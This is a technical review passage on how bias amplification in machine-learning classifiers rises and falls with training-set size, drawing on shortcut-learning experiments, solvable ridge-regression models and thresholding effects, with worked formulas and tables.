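With extremely small samples, even the direction of a measured gap may be wrong. Zhioua and Binkytė used linear regression to predict the first-year grades of law students and compared the errors for women and men. With fewer than 20 training examples, random variation between samples was large enough to reverse the gap, so that it favoured women instead of men.

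Small samples also make bias harder to correct. Zhioua and colleagues tested reweighing, which gives some training examples more influence so that group and outcome are no longer linked in the weighted data, and GerryFair, which builds fairness constraints into training. Both worked poorly with small samples, and the gaps approached zero only as the training set grew. In a separate test with the sample size fixed at around 1,000 records, reweighing kept the gaps close to zero even when one group was very rare, while GerryFair widened them.

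The sample of 100 people shows why reweighing needs more data. Only about three of the 30 women would have the positive outcome, and the standard method would count each of them between six and seven times. Anything unusual about those three women would then strongly affect the model.

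## Why amplification peaks at intermediate sizes

The peak that Hall and colleagues found at intermediate sizes appears at more than one level of dataset bias (ε). When they plotted amplification against overconfidence for training sets of different sizes, using three values of ε, they again saw amplification rise and then fall.

The study does not explain the peak, but its other experiments suggest an explanation. If the group is easier to recognize than the class, a classifier learns the group cue first and relies on it until it has learned the class cue well. At intermediate sizes, it would have enough images to learn the group cue, colour inversion, but too few to learn 100 kinds of object. In the accounting model, the classifier has mostly stopped guessing by then but still relies on the group cue.

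### Which cue is easier to learn

Hall and colleagues tracked 50 networks as they trained on the full CIFAR-100 set at ε = 0.3. Amplification was strongest in the early epochs and fell gradually as accuracy rose. They think the networks learned inversion first because it was the quickest way to reduce the training loss. Inversion alone gives the right answer for 80% of the images. The network needs to use the object in the picture to classify the other 20% correctly, so further training makes it rely more on the object.

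Amplification declined overall, but it seemed to creep up each time the training schedule cut the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment), and it was rising slightly at the end. Hall and colleagues suggest that a large network that already recognizes the class can still lower its training loss by using the group to become more confident. They offer this to explain amplification in high-capacity networks, but it could also account for the late rise.

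Early amplification depends on which cue is easier to learn, so unfinished training alone does not explain it. Hall and colleagues tested this by swapping the roles of the two cues, so that the network had to predict whether an image was inverted and the kind of object determined the group. After the swap, the networks dampened bias early in training, and the dampening largely disappeared later. The comparison is convincing because the kind of image, the network and ε all stayed the same.

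The accounting model predicts this dampening. A network that ignores the group and makes random errors on 10% of the images scores −0.06 at ε = 0.3, and the score approaches zero as the errors disappear.

A third experiment varied the difficulty of the cues by degrees. Each image was a weighted average of two CIFAR-10 photographs, one showing the class (an airplane, say) and the other showing the group (a bird):

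image = η × group photograph + (1 − η) × class photograph

At η = 0 only the class photograph is visible, and at η = 1 only the group photograph. The networks dampened bias when the group photograph was faint. Amplification began to rise once η passed 0.5 and became positive at higher values.

The results at the two extremes are unsurprising because only one cue is present. The middle of the range is more informative because both cues are present and their balance shifts gradually. But at high η, the class photograph may be too faint to identify, however many examples the network is trained on. Some of the amplification there may therefore come from missing information rather than slow learning.

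Nam, Cha and colleagues had earlier tried a similar swap in *Learning from Failure* (2020), using coloured digits and photographs distorted in various ways. They trained networks on biased sets in which 99% of the images fitted the pattern, then tested them on images in which the two attributes were unrelated.

| What the network predicts | Linked attribute | Accuracy after unbiased training | Accuracy after biased training |
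|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Digit | 100.0% | 99.97% |
| Digit | Colour | 96.4% | 50.3% |
| Type of distortion | Object | 99.6% | 98.3% |
| Object | Type of distortion | 80.0% | 22.7% |

The link lowered accuracy substantially only when the other attribute was easier to learn. Accuracy doesn't measure how much each network amplified the bias, but the asymmetry matches the one Hall and colleagues found.

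Nam and colleagues also tracked the loss during training. When the linked attribute was easier to learn, the loss on images that went against the pattern rose at first, and fell only after the loss on the other images had nearly reached zero. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for such an early rise in a simplified model. In terms of ε, the strength of the group cue multiplied by 2ε must exceed the strength of the class cue. Strength here means how quickly the model learns from a cue at the start of training. At ε = 0.3, the group cue would have to be more than 1.7 times as strong as the class cue, so an easier group cue may not cause an early rise if its link with the class is weak.

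### From training time to training-set size

None of these experiments varied the number of images, so they do not prove the analogy between a network with a medium-sized training set and a network early in its training.

There is reason to doubt the comparison with early training, because a network at that stage has not yet fitted its training images, whereas the networks with smaller training sets may have memorized many of theirs. If they used accidental details to memorize the images that go against the pattern, they could have learned little about the objects and still relied on the group to classify new images. The result would look like early training but have a different cause.

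The two curves also start differently, since amplification is low with a small training set but not after brief training. The training-time results therefore parallel only the falling part of the size curve.

Training longer does mean using more data when a network sees each example only once. LaBonte and Muthukumar trained their small network this way, with 5,000 new examples at each step. In simulations where the shortcut failed often enough, the network's reliance on it grew exponentially and then shrank. It shrank because a network that relies on the shortcut makes confident mistakes on the exceptions, and these large errors push its weights back. Several neurons began to learn the real rule around step 500, after about 2.5 million examples. Other neurons continued to respond to the shortcut, so the network never stopped relying on it completely.

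*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) connects more directly to the limited-data case. It uses artificial strings of +1s and −1s in which one rule determines the class. A simpler rule, which acts as the group cue here, usually agrees with the class, doing so in a fraction ½ + ε of the examples.

Part of their analysis shows why an easy cue delays a harder one. Suppose a network has learned only the group cue and gives each group's favoured class a probability of ½ + ε. Its remaining error is ½ − ε on an example that fits the pattern and ½ + ε on one that does not. Weighting these errors by how often each kind of example occurs gives

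(½ + ε)(½ − ε) + (½ − ε)(½ + ε) = ½ − 2ε²

A network that had learned nothing would have an error of ½ on every example. The size of the error determines how much each example changes the weights, so learning of the class cue slows to 1 − 4ε² times its normal rate. That is 64% at ε = 0.3, 36% at ε = 0.4 and 4% at ε = 0.49.

Qiu and colleagues found that simpler shortcuts and stronger correlations slowed the learning of the real rule. Where learning was slower, networks also performed worse when trained on a limited number of examples. An easy group cue thus seems to increase both the time and the number of examples a network needs. With an unlimited supply of new examples, their networks eventually learned the real rule perfectly, even at ε = 0.49. These results are the best support for the analogy, though they come from artificial data and concern accuracy rather than bias amplification.

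A direct test would repeat the role swap at every training-set size. If the proposal is right, the peak should vanish when the class is the easier cue. In the blending task, the peak should move to larger training sets as the class photograph becomes fainter.

### Many weak features

Amplification can also come from many weak features. Leino and colleagues studied this in logistic regression, which predicts a class from a weighted sum of features. When a few features are strong predictors of the class and hundreds are weak, the best possible model gives each weak feature a small weight. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, tends to give the weak features too much weight when examples are scarce. This excess largely cancels out if about as many weak features favor one class as the other, but if most favor the same class, it adds up and the model predicts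 that class too often.

Leino and colleagues demonstrated the effect with artificial data. They made the two classes equally common, because even the best possible classifier can over-predict the more common class when the frequencies differ. Each class had one strong feature pointing to it, and all the weak features pointed to the same class. In one series of runs, the weak features had ten times the variance of the strong ones, so the ideal weight for a weak feature was a tenth of that for a strong one. They trained models on 100, 500 and 1,000 examples and averaged the results over 100 runs.

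Over-prediction increased with the number of weak features and decreased with the number of examples. A second series of experiments fixed the number of features at 256 and varied the noise in the weak ones. With more examples, the weak features had to be noisier before they caused over-prediction. In another artificial dataset, with 1,000 weak features, the models over-predicted the favoured class by 24 percentage points and were right only 75% of the time.

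Too much weight on noisy features does not fully explain over-prediction. The two classes in these data have the same spread, so the noise would cause equally many errors in both directions if the model's constant placed the threshold halfway between them. Over-prediction therefore also requires a constant that misplaces the threshold. This fits Leino and colleagues' comparison of training methods. Logistic regression and another linear classifier, the support vector machine, were equally biased when trained by stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time. With other training methods, the effect was weaker or nearly absent.

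The mechanism also occurs in deep networks. Leino and colleagues trained one to predict whether people in the CelebA portraits had been labelled attractive, and it over-predicted that label by 7.7 percentage points. When they removed the less influential features from the network's final layer, the excess fell to 0.2 points and accuracy rose from 79.6% to 79.9%.

Their measure doesn't distinguish between groups, but the mechanism could affect groups too. In the painting example, hair, clothing and dozens of background details might each reveal a little about a person's gender. If a model gave all of them too much weight, it would predict painting too often for women and too rarely for men. These errors could cancel in the overall painting rate, so painting would not be over-predicted overall, but BiasAmp A→T would be well above zero.

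Hall and colleagues found that amplification dips at the smallest training sizes, but Leino and colleagues did not. The choice of measure can explain only part of the difference. Random guessing pulls BiasAmp A→T below zero and over-prediction only down to zero, but over-prediction would still have fallen if the smallest samples had led mainly to guessing.

The range of sizes is no better an explanation. Hall and colleagues found reduced amplification with 5,000 images, and Leino and colleagues' training sets were all far smaller. If the number of examples alone determined the reduction, it should have been obvious in their results too. It could still occur below 100 examples, since the number needed to learn a cue depends on the task.

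The remaining factors are the model and its features. A linear model receives its features ready-made, whereas an image network must first learn to detect them. But Zhioua and colleagues also used ready-made features when they trained logistic regressions on census records, and they found smaller gaps with small samples. One difference is that sex was a single column in those records, while Leino and colleagues spread the tendency toward one class over hundreds of features. With a small sample, the estimate of a single weight can easily be wrong. Across hundreds of weights, the random errors partly cancel and the shared tendency remains, so the bias can appear even with very little data. This seems the most likely explanation, but nobody appears to have tested it. A simulation could do so by spreading the same group cue over one, ten or 250 features and computing BiasAmp A→T at each sample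 size.

### Small minorities and the number of updates

Gradient descent reduces a total loss summed over all the training examples, so a minority that makes up 3% of them contributes only 3% of the terms. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) prove that if the minority's contribution is small enough, a step that reduces the total loss also reduces the majority's loss almost everywhere. Training can therefore first reach a predictor that ignores the minority, which they call stereotypical. The minority has much influence on the direction of training only near that point, where the majority's loss is almost flat. Progress is then slow because the minority's contribution is small.

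A one-parameter example shows how slowly gradient descent moves past the stereotypical value. The minority's loss has 1% of the majority's weight, and the step size is 0.01. Gradient descent takes about 525 steps to reach the stereotypical value, then roughly 450 more to close 99% of the remaining gap, although that gap is only about 1/200 of the distance already covered.

Bachoc and colleagues reduced CIFAR-10 to trucks and automobiles, with automobiles making up about 3% of the images. They first trained an 18-layer ResNet on the trucks alone, then continued training it on all the images. Over 30 runs, the second stage took 469 epochs on average, even though the network's weights changed by only about 0.6% overall.

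This is the effect of a deliberately bad start. In a separate comparison, a network with such a start needed about 600 epochs to classify more than 99% of the automobiles correctly, while one that started from random weights needed about 140. A third network, also started from random weights, passed 99% overall accuracy after only 100 epochs. A developer who watched only overall accuracy would have stopped there, although the network's loss on the automobiles was still much higher.

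The minority in this experiment is one of the two classes, so there is no separate group whose link with the class could be amplified. A test on the Adult census records comes closer. Its minority was high-income women, who made up 3% of the training set. A neural network for tabular data took about five times as many epochs to reach 90% accuracy on these women as to reach 90% overall. Until a model learns to recognize them, it will tend to predict too few high incomes among women. Women in these records already have high incomes less often than men, so this would amplify the bias.

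Most of these figures describe accuracy on the training data, which can overstate the benefits of long training. Bachoc and colleagues also trained boosted trees on the Adult records. As they added trees, accuracy on high-income women rose from 55% to 85% in the training data but only from 53% to 60% in the test data. Overall test accuracy fell from 86.8% to 85.8%. Much of the training-data gain for high-income women therefore did not extend to women outside the training set.

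The number of updates complicates any comparison between training sets of different sizes. If a developer collects ten times as many images and still trains for 500 epochs, the network receives ten times as many updates. Amplification may then fall because the network has trained for longer, and the developer would wrongly attribute the fall to the new images.

Keeping the number of updates fixed creates the opposite risk. With ten times as many images, training would last 50 epochs instead of 500. In Hall and colleagues' training-time experiment, which used 50,000 images, amplification was highest in the early epochs. Adding data could therefore appear to increase amplification when the actual cause was ending training too soon.

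In Hall and colleagues' experiments, the number of different images that went against the pattern grew with the training set. They held the number of updates constant, so a shortage of updates on the smaller sets cannot explain the peak they found. Their subsets also kept the same proportions, so the minority's share of the loss cannot explain it either.

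## What solvable models predict as data grow

Image networks are too complicated for anyone to calculate how much bias they will amplify, but for some simpler models, researchers have derived formulas that give the average amplification at any training-set size. These formulas show which conditions are enough to make amplification rise and then fall as the training set grows, although they can't prove that the same conditions caused this pattern in Hall and colleagues' networks.

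### A regression with class cues and group cues

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. Each example has *d* class cues, which determine the label apart from random noise, and *d* group cues, which do not themselves affect the label but are correlated with the class cues. In the paper's illustration, the class cues are the pixels of a boat and the group cues are the blue background.

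Training minimizes the average squared error plus a ridge penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. When a class cue and a group cue carry nearly the same information, the penalty for weights of ½ and ½ is half the penalty for weights of 1 and 0, so the model shifts some weight from the class cue to the group cue. Without a penalty, and with at least 2*d* examples, the model does not rely on the group cues on average.

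Bombari and Mondelli measure this reliance by keeping an example's group cues and replacing its class cues with those of an unrelated example. The mixed image might show a truck in front of the boat's background. Their measure, C, is the covariance between the model's output for the mixed example and the original example's label. It is zero if the output does not depend on the background.

Their main theorem gives a formula for C when *d* and the number of training examples, *n*, are both large. The formula depends on *n* only through an effective penalty, τ. A model trained on *n* examples with penalty λ has, on average, the same weights as a model trained on unlimited examples with the larger penalty τ. As *n* grows, τ falls towards λ.

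The simplest case has *d* separate pairs of cues. Every cue has a variance of 1, and the class cue and group cue in each pair have correlation α. The effective penalty is then the positive solution of

$$1-\frac{\lambda}{\tau}=\frac{d}{n}\left(\frac{1+\alpha}{1+\alpha+\tau}+\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\alpha+\tau}\right)$$

and the theorem reduces to

$$C=\frac{\alpha^2\tau}{(1+\tau)^2-\alpha^2}$$

C is zero at τ = 0, peaks at τ = √(1 − α²), and approaches zero again as τ grows very large. Bombari and Mondelli use the theorem to study the penalty and do not plot C against the number of examples. But because τ depends on *n*, the formula also gives C as a function of training-set size. The next table shows this relationship for α = 0.6 and λ = 0.1.

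| Examples per pair of cues (*n*/*d*) | Effective penalty τ | C | Weight on group cue ÷ weight on class cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 20 | 0.016 | 0.58 |
| 0.32 | 5 | 0.051 | 0.53 |
| 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.100 | 0.33 |
| 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.081 | 0.19 |
| 3.1 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.14 |
| 19 | 0.11 | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| Unlimited | 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.08 |

As data grow, C rises and then falls, but the ratio of the average weights, ατ/(1 + τ − α²), shown in the last column, only falls. C is low at the top of the table, where data are scarcest, because a heavy effective penalty shrinks all the weights and therefore every output. The model relies most on the group cue there, relative to the class cue, but its outputs are too small to covary much with anything.

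Halving every output halves C but does not change any hard prediction, so shrinkage alone cannot explain why a classifier trained on few examples amplifies bias less.

### From outputs to hard predictions

Small samples also add random variation to the weights. The proof of the theorem describes both this variation and the average weights, so one can calculate BiasAmp A→T from it, although Bombari and Mondelli do not do so.

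We can define an example's class as the sign of its label, and its group as the sign of a weighted sum of its group cues, using the same weights that produce the label from the class cues. At α = 0.6, about 70% of examples then fit the pattern, so ε is about 0.205. The figures below assume that label noise is negligible.

| Examples per pair of cues | BiasAmp A→T from the average weights alone | BiasAmp A→T with the random part included | Accuracy with the random part included |
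|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | +0.106 | −0.134 | 58.1% |
| 0.32 | +0.099 | −0.075 | 65.3% |
| 1.1 | +0.070 | +0.013 | 80.2% |
| 2.1 | +0.043 | +0.031 | 90.0% |
| 3.1 | +0.033 | +0.029 | 93.7% |
| 19 | +0.021 | +0.021 | 97.6% |
| Unlimited | +0.020 | +0.020 | 98.0% |

With the average weights alone, amplification is highest for the smallest training set and falls as the set grows. When the random part is included, amplification rises from well below zero, peaks at about two examples per pair of cues and then declines, while accuracy rises throughout. Hall and colleagues found the same pattern.

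The random part has the same effect as guessing in the accounting model, and it shrinks faster than the reliance on the group as the training set grows. In this model, the score is therefore low for small training sets even though the classifier relies strongly on the group.

The model has one layer of weights, and its group cues are no easier to learn than its class cues. A penalty and a small sample are therefore enough to make amplification rise and then fall, without a deep network or an easy group cue. Hall and colleagues used weight decay, a form of the same penalty, but nobody has shown that it caused the peak they found. They also found amplification mainly when the group was easier to recognize than the class, which this example cannot explain.

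### Where the curve ends

In this example, the model still amplifies bias even with unlimited data. It misclassifies about 2% of examples, always in the direction of the group's pattern. The fixed penalty causes this remaining amplification. Irreducible uncertainty can also keep amplification above zero, but it is not the cause here.

The floor therefore depends on how the penalty scales with the training set. Here the penalty, λ times the squared weights, is added to the *average* error, so its relative influence is the same with a million examples as with a thousand. If a developer instead adds a fixed penalty to the *total* error, its relative influence shrinks as examples accumulate, and the floor disappears.

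A classifier still relies on the group cues when the penalty is chosen by test performance. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough examples per feature and uncorrelated class cues of equal variance, the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in a range where C is positive and still rising. The group cues help predict the label as long as the test data contain the same correlation. In an experiment with boats and trucks from CIFAR-10, backgrounds that were easier to learn led to a higher C and a lower test loss.

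A network can also behave as if it had a penalty when its developer has set none. Bombari and Mondelli trained a two-layer network on coloured digits and on the boats and trucks, and it still relied on the group cues when λ was close to zero. They explain this with a random-features model, a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random starting values. When this network is much wider than the number of examples, its predictions match those of linear regression with the penalty

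$$\tilde\lambda=\frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2}+\frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\,p}\,\lambda$$

Here *p* is the number of trainable weights, and μ̃²/μ₁² measures how far the network's activation function, which transforms each neuron's input, departs from a straight line. This ratio is about 0.1 for the common tanh function. The first term remains when λ is zero, but it shrinks as *n* grows. With α = 0.6 and no explicit penalty, C would fall from about 0.042 at 3.7 examples per pair of cues to 0.005 at 22, so more data would remove nearly all of the reliance.

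A network that has to learn its own features may not improve so smoothly. In the shortcut model of LaBonte and Muthukumar, the first layer must learn the real rule. They prove that if the initial weights are very small, the network fails to learn this rule even with far more examples than it would need without the shortcut. Once the shortcut classifies most examples confidently, those examples have little further effect on the weights. But the proof assumes almost no exceptions to the shortcut, while the correlation in the regression example stays at 0.6.

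### Error gaps between groups

Subramonian and colleagues also analyze ridge regression, but their theory lets the true relation between features and label differ between the two groups and doesn't require any feature to serve as a group cue. Their ratio divides the groups' error gap under a shared model by the gap under separate models.

Their main example has two groups of equal size with equally noisy labels. Group 1's features have twice the variance of group 2's, and the penalty is almost zero. The ratio depends on the number of features per training example. It is close to 1 when features far outnumber examples, peaks when the two numbers are equal, and is also high when examples are plentiful. It stays above 1 throughout.

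Their formulas also give the errors behind the ratio. The figures below are squared errors, leaving out the noise in the labels.

| Training examples per feature | Shared model, group 1 | Shared model, group 2 | Separate model, group 1 | Separate model, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 20.4 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Unlimited | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |

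At 1.1 examples per feature, the shared model's gap is more than 20 times the gap between the separate models. The shared model is very unstable at this size, and its erratic weights raise group 1's error about twice as much because that group's features vary more. The separate models each train on half the data, so they become most unstable later, at two examples per feature overall.

With plentiful data the instability disappears, but one set of weights cannot fit two different relations. The shared model's weights end up twice as close to group 1's true weights as to group 2's, because group 1's features vary more and so have more influence on the total error. The errors approach 2/9 for group 1 and 4/9 for group 2. As the data grow from ten examples per feature to an unlimited number, both errors fall, but the gap between them grows from 0.08 to 0.22.

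This misfit explains why the gap persists, but the ratio is high mainly because its denominator is tiny. The separate models have almost exactly equal errors from four examples per feature onwards. If both groups had the same true relation, the shared model's gap would vanish with enough data, yet the ratio could still be enormous. A developer who wants to know whether one group is worse off should look at the errors rather than the ratio.

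The ratio can also stay constant while both gaps shrink. Subramonian and colleagues analyze a case where the variance of the features declines at a different rate in each group, and the label noise in group 2 has *c* times the variance of the label noise in group 1. With very many features and more examples than features in each group, the ratio approaches *c*/|*c* − 1|, which does not depend on the number of examples. At *c* = 2, going from 4 to 20 examples per feature would cut both gaps to a ninth, but the ratio would remain 2.

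Training one model on both groups can help the group with noisier labels if both groups follow the same rule. Subramonian and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST by mislabeling 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green digits. The shared model had a small gap in error between the groups because it could learn the rule from the cleaner red digits. The gap was much larger when each group had its own model.

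### When more data raise the error itself

The instability at equal numbers of features and examples also occurs without any groups. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, analyses a model with *d* features, no penalty and slightly noisy labels. If the true weights have length 1 and the noise has variance σ², the expected error beyond the noise is approximately

$$\left(1-\frac{n}{d}\right)+\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{d-n}\quad\text{for } n<d,\qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-d}\quad\text{for } n>d$$

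With 1,000 features and σ = 0.1, the error changes as follows:

| Training examples | Approximate error |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.19 |
| 990 | 1.00 |
| 1,010 | 1.00 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 |

Adding 90 examples to a set of 900 makes the model about five times worse. With far fewer examples than features, many sets of weights fit the training data exactly, and gradient descent finds the set with the smallest weights. When there are as many examples as features, only one set fits. It has to reproduce the noise in every label, which takes very large weights, so the model does badly on new examples. With more examples than features, the model can no longer fit all the noise, and further examples average it out.

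Loog and Viering, in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, trace this peak to a 1989 study of a linear classifier. They distinguish it from "dipping", in which the error reaches a minimum as the training set grows, then rises and never returns to that minimum. Dipping requires a model that cannot represent the true relation and a training objective that differs from the test measure. Both conditions are common in classification, where developers usually train a model to minimize a smooth loss but judge it by its error rate.

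Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, looked for such irregularities in the learning curves of 28 methods on 265 datasets. About 14% of the curves either worsened at some point or failed to show steadily diminishing returns. The share was 5.3% for logistic regression, 17.0% for a ridge classifier and 27.9% for a simple neural network. These figures combine several kinds of irregularity, so they do not measure how often error peaks when the number of features equals the number of examples.

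This peak is probably not the one that Hall and colleagues found, since their networks became steadily more accurate. It would also tend to lower BiasAmp A→T, because large random weights bring hard predictions close to coin tosses, which score −ε. A classifier near the error peak could therefore show less amplification by that measure where the ratio of Subramonian and colleagues is highest.

A well-chosen penalty can reduce the error peak, as the title of *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) indicates. In double descent, error falls, rises and then falls again. But in Bombari and Mondelli's model, a penalty also shifts weight onto the group cues. A developer who adds a penalty to stabilize a small-sample model should therefore check its effect on amplification as well as accuracy.

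## Why larger training sets amplify less, and where the decline stops

A classifier trained on a limited sample makes mistakes that the same kind of classifier would not make with unlimited data. This extra error, called estimation error, shrinks as the training set grows. Hall and colleagues explain the falling part of their curve this way, saying that more images let the network model the data more accurately, which reduces amplification.

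Images that go against the group's pattern probably matter most. At ε = 0.3, the smallest training set would contain about ten such images for each kind of object, few enough for a network to memorize. The full set would contain about 100, and learning what the object looks like may then be an easier way to fit them than memorizing them.

A perfect classifier has zero amplification, but more data can make a classifier perfect only if the features determine the class. In photographs of objects, they nearly always do. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) cites an error rate of 0.05% for a network on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Since amplification cannot exceed the error rate, it could in principle fall almost to zero on such images. Records about people can leave the class uncertain. Wang and Russakovsky point out that two identical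 photographs have the same correct label, but two defendants with the same recorded features may go on to behave differently. This uncertainty is irreducible, so it can keep amplification well above zero however large the training set becomes.

### What the best possible classifier amplifies

Leino and colleagues derived a formula for how much the best possible classifier over-predicts the more common of two classes. The features follow bell curves with the same spread in both classes, and they are independent of one another within each class. The more common class has frequency p*. The separation D is the distance between the two classes' average features, measured in standard deviations. The over-prediction is

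$$B = 1-p^*-(1-p^*)\,\Phi\!\left(\beta+\tfrac{D}{2}\right)-p^*\,\Phi\!\left(\beta-\tfrac{D}{2}\right),\qquad \beta=-\frac{1}{D}\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}$$

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Leino and colleagues do not consider groups, but the formula also works within a single group if the classifier always recognizes the group and the other features behave in the same way in both groups. At ε = 0.3, the favoured class makes up 80% of each group, so p* = 0.8. Each group's favoured class then has the same excess, and that excess is BiasAmp A→T. For D = 1, β is −ln 4, or −1.386, and

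B = 0.2 − 0.2 × Φ(−0.886) − 0.8 × Φ(−1.886)
= 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.1877 − 0.8 × 0.0296
≈ 0.139

Of 100 people, 20 belong to the less common class. The classifier finds about four of them and wrongly adds about two others, so it puts about six people in that class instead of 20.

| Separation D | Accuracy from the class cue alone | Exceptions to the pattern classified correctly | Lowest error: BiasAmp A→T | Lowest error: accuracy |
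|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 0.200 | 80.0% |
| 1 | 69.1% | 18.8% | 0.139 | 81.4% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 62.1% | 0.040 | 88.8% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 95.1% | 0.002 | 98.3% |

The last two columns assume unlimited training data.

The floor also depends on the dataset bias. *Systematic Bias in Sample Inference and its Effect on Machine Learning* (2023) predicts that a decision threshold distorts a rate more the further that rate is from one half. In the formula, this holds only up to a point, because a rate close to 100% has little room to grow. The floor peaks at an ε of about 0.27 when D = 1 and about 0.35 when D = 2.

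Hall and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied ε. Amplification peaked at an intermediate value, which was lower for CIFAR-100 than for Fashion MNIST, whose clothing images are easier to classify. The agreement is suggestive at best, because their networks also had estimation error and the two experiments used networks of different depths.

Leino and colleagues compared their formula with four real datasets, using a simple classifier that treats the features as independent. The last column below comes from putting their values of D and p* into the formula.

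| Dataset | D | p* | Measured over-prediction | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug consumption | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Diabetes | 1.15 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Banknotes | 1.87 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Breast cancer | 1.81 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The formula matches the data only roughly, but the two datasets with the weakest separation and the most uneven classes do have the largest excess, as it predicts.

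### How amplification approaches the floor

The same formula can illustrate the decline itself. Suppose 1,000 features together give a separation of D = 2, and the classifier has to estimate each class's average features from *n* training examples, half from each class. Sampling error leads it to weight the features badly. With *k* features, the separation it achieves is approximately

$$D_{\text{achieved}}=\frac{D}{\sqrt{1+4k/(nD^2)}}$$

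If the classifier still turns its scores into correct probabilities, putting this smaller separation into the formula gives its amplification.

| Training examples | Separation achieved | BiasAmp A→T | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.192 | 80.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.41 | 0.085 | 84.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.91 | 0.045 | 88.1% |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 0.040 | 88.8% |

Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 examples removes nearly half of the amplification. All further data remove only another 0.005. Amplification shows no initial rise here because this classifier recognizes the group and weights its evidence correctly from the start.

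Real classifiers may not improve so steadily. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) study models that learn partly from earlier models' predictions. Their theory assumes that the gap between prediction bias and label bias does not grow with the dataset. They consider this reasonable in most experiments, especially when developers tune the regularization, but say it is not guaranteed.

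### Thresholding as the cause

The floor comes from thresholding, which can exaggerate a link even when the probabilities are correct, as in the painting example.

If ten women each have an 80% chance of painting given the classifier's inputs, a threshold of one half labels all ten as painters, and eight of those labels are correct on average. Drawing each prediction at random, with an 80% chance of "painting", would label eight women as painters on average and remove the excess. But each random prediction is correct with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so only 6.8 of the ten would be correct on average.

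Random predictions are also inconsistent. If the classifier assessed the same woman twice, it would give different answers 32% of the time. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) argues that this inconsistency violates intuitive ideas of fairness, and that people can exploit it by trying repeatedly until they get the answer they want.

Thresholding has a large effect in practice. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) examined a commercial file that predicts American voters' race from information such as name and address. In North Carolina, the file labeled 28.2% fewer voters as African-American than identified themselves that way. Inaccurate probabilities accounted for 16.3 percentage points of that shortfall, and choosing the most probable label for each voter accounted for the other 11.9.

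In this example, race is the class and a voter's county can serve as the group. Choosing the most probable label made majority-white counties appear even whiter, amplifying the link between county and race.

Dong and colleagues also prove that, when the probabilities are correct, the excess is at most the average probability the classifier gives to wrong answers. For the ten women, that limit is 0.32 and the actual excess is 0.20.

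Text generators have a related problem. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaDA, a language model that fills in a blank text over several steps. At each step it draws a word for every gap but keeps only the most probable draws, so less likely words tend to drop out. Across 60 occupations, this rule exaggerated the model's own gender probabilities. Leaving aside a separate overall shift toward men, the measured relationship implies that a gender with a 70% probability would appear about 82% of the time. When Che and colleagues drew the main character's gender first, the stories followed the model's probabilities and became more fluent. A made-up character has no correct gender, so drawing it at random does not reduce accuracy as it does in classification.

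### Networks that behave as if they drew at random

Some networks reproduce the rates in their labels without any deliberate randomness. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) mislabelled 30% of the cats in a training set as objects, then trained a network to separate animals from objects until it fitted every training label. The network classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects, whereas the best possible classifier would classify every cat as an animal, since 70% of cats had that label.

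Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture that such networks match the label rates within any category they could learn to recognize, to within their error in recognizing it. Networks trained on the full CIFAR-100 set recognized colour inversion 96% of the time, so amplification there should be at most about 0.04 if the conjecture holds. The conjecture may not apply exactly to Hall and colleagues' networks, which trained on randomly altered images and may not have fitted every label.

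A network of this kind gives the same photograph the same answer every time, unlike random drawing, but it still loses accuracy. In the cat experiment, matching the label rates would mean agreeing with about 58% of the labels on a similarly mislabelled set of cats, compared with 70% for the best classifier. The matching disappeared when Nakkiran and Bansal stopped training early.

### How to lower the floor

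Adding informative features lowers the floor by increasing D. When features are independent within each class, D² is the sum of their squared separations. At ε = 0.3, one feature with a separation of 1 gives a floor of 0.139, two such features (D = 1.41) give 0.085, and four (D = 2) give 0.040.

Each added feature also gives the model more to estimate. According to *JUCAL* (2026), extra rows in a data table reduce the uncertainty that comes from limited training data, while extra columns tend to increase that uncertainty but can reduce the uncertainty that would remain even with unlimited rows. A developer who adds many features may therefore also need more examples.

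Cleaner measurements have a similar effect. If all the spread within each class comes from random measurement error, averaging four independent measurements halves the spread and doubles D. At ε = 0.3, raising D from 1 to 2 would remove more than two-thirds of the amplification at the floor. Correcting random labelling errors can also reduce the remaining uncertainty.

A developer can remove the excess without new features by setting a separate threshold for each group, instead of drawing at random, so that the predicted rates match the expected ones. This changes the least certain predictions. Dong and colleagues used a related method that chooses all the labels together. The table compares the rules in the D = 1 example and in their North Carolina data, where each county is a group.

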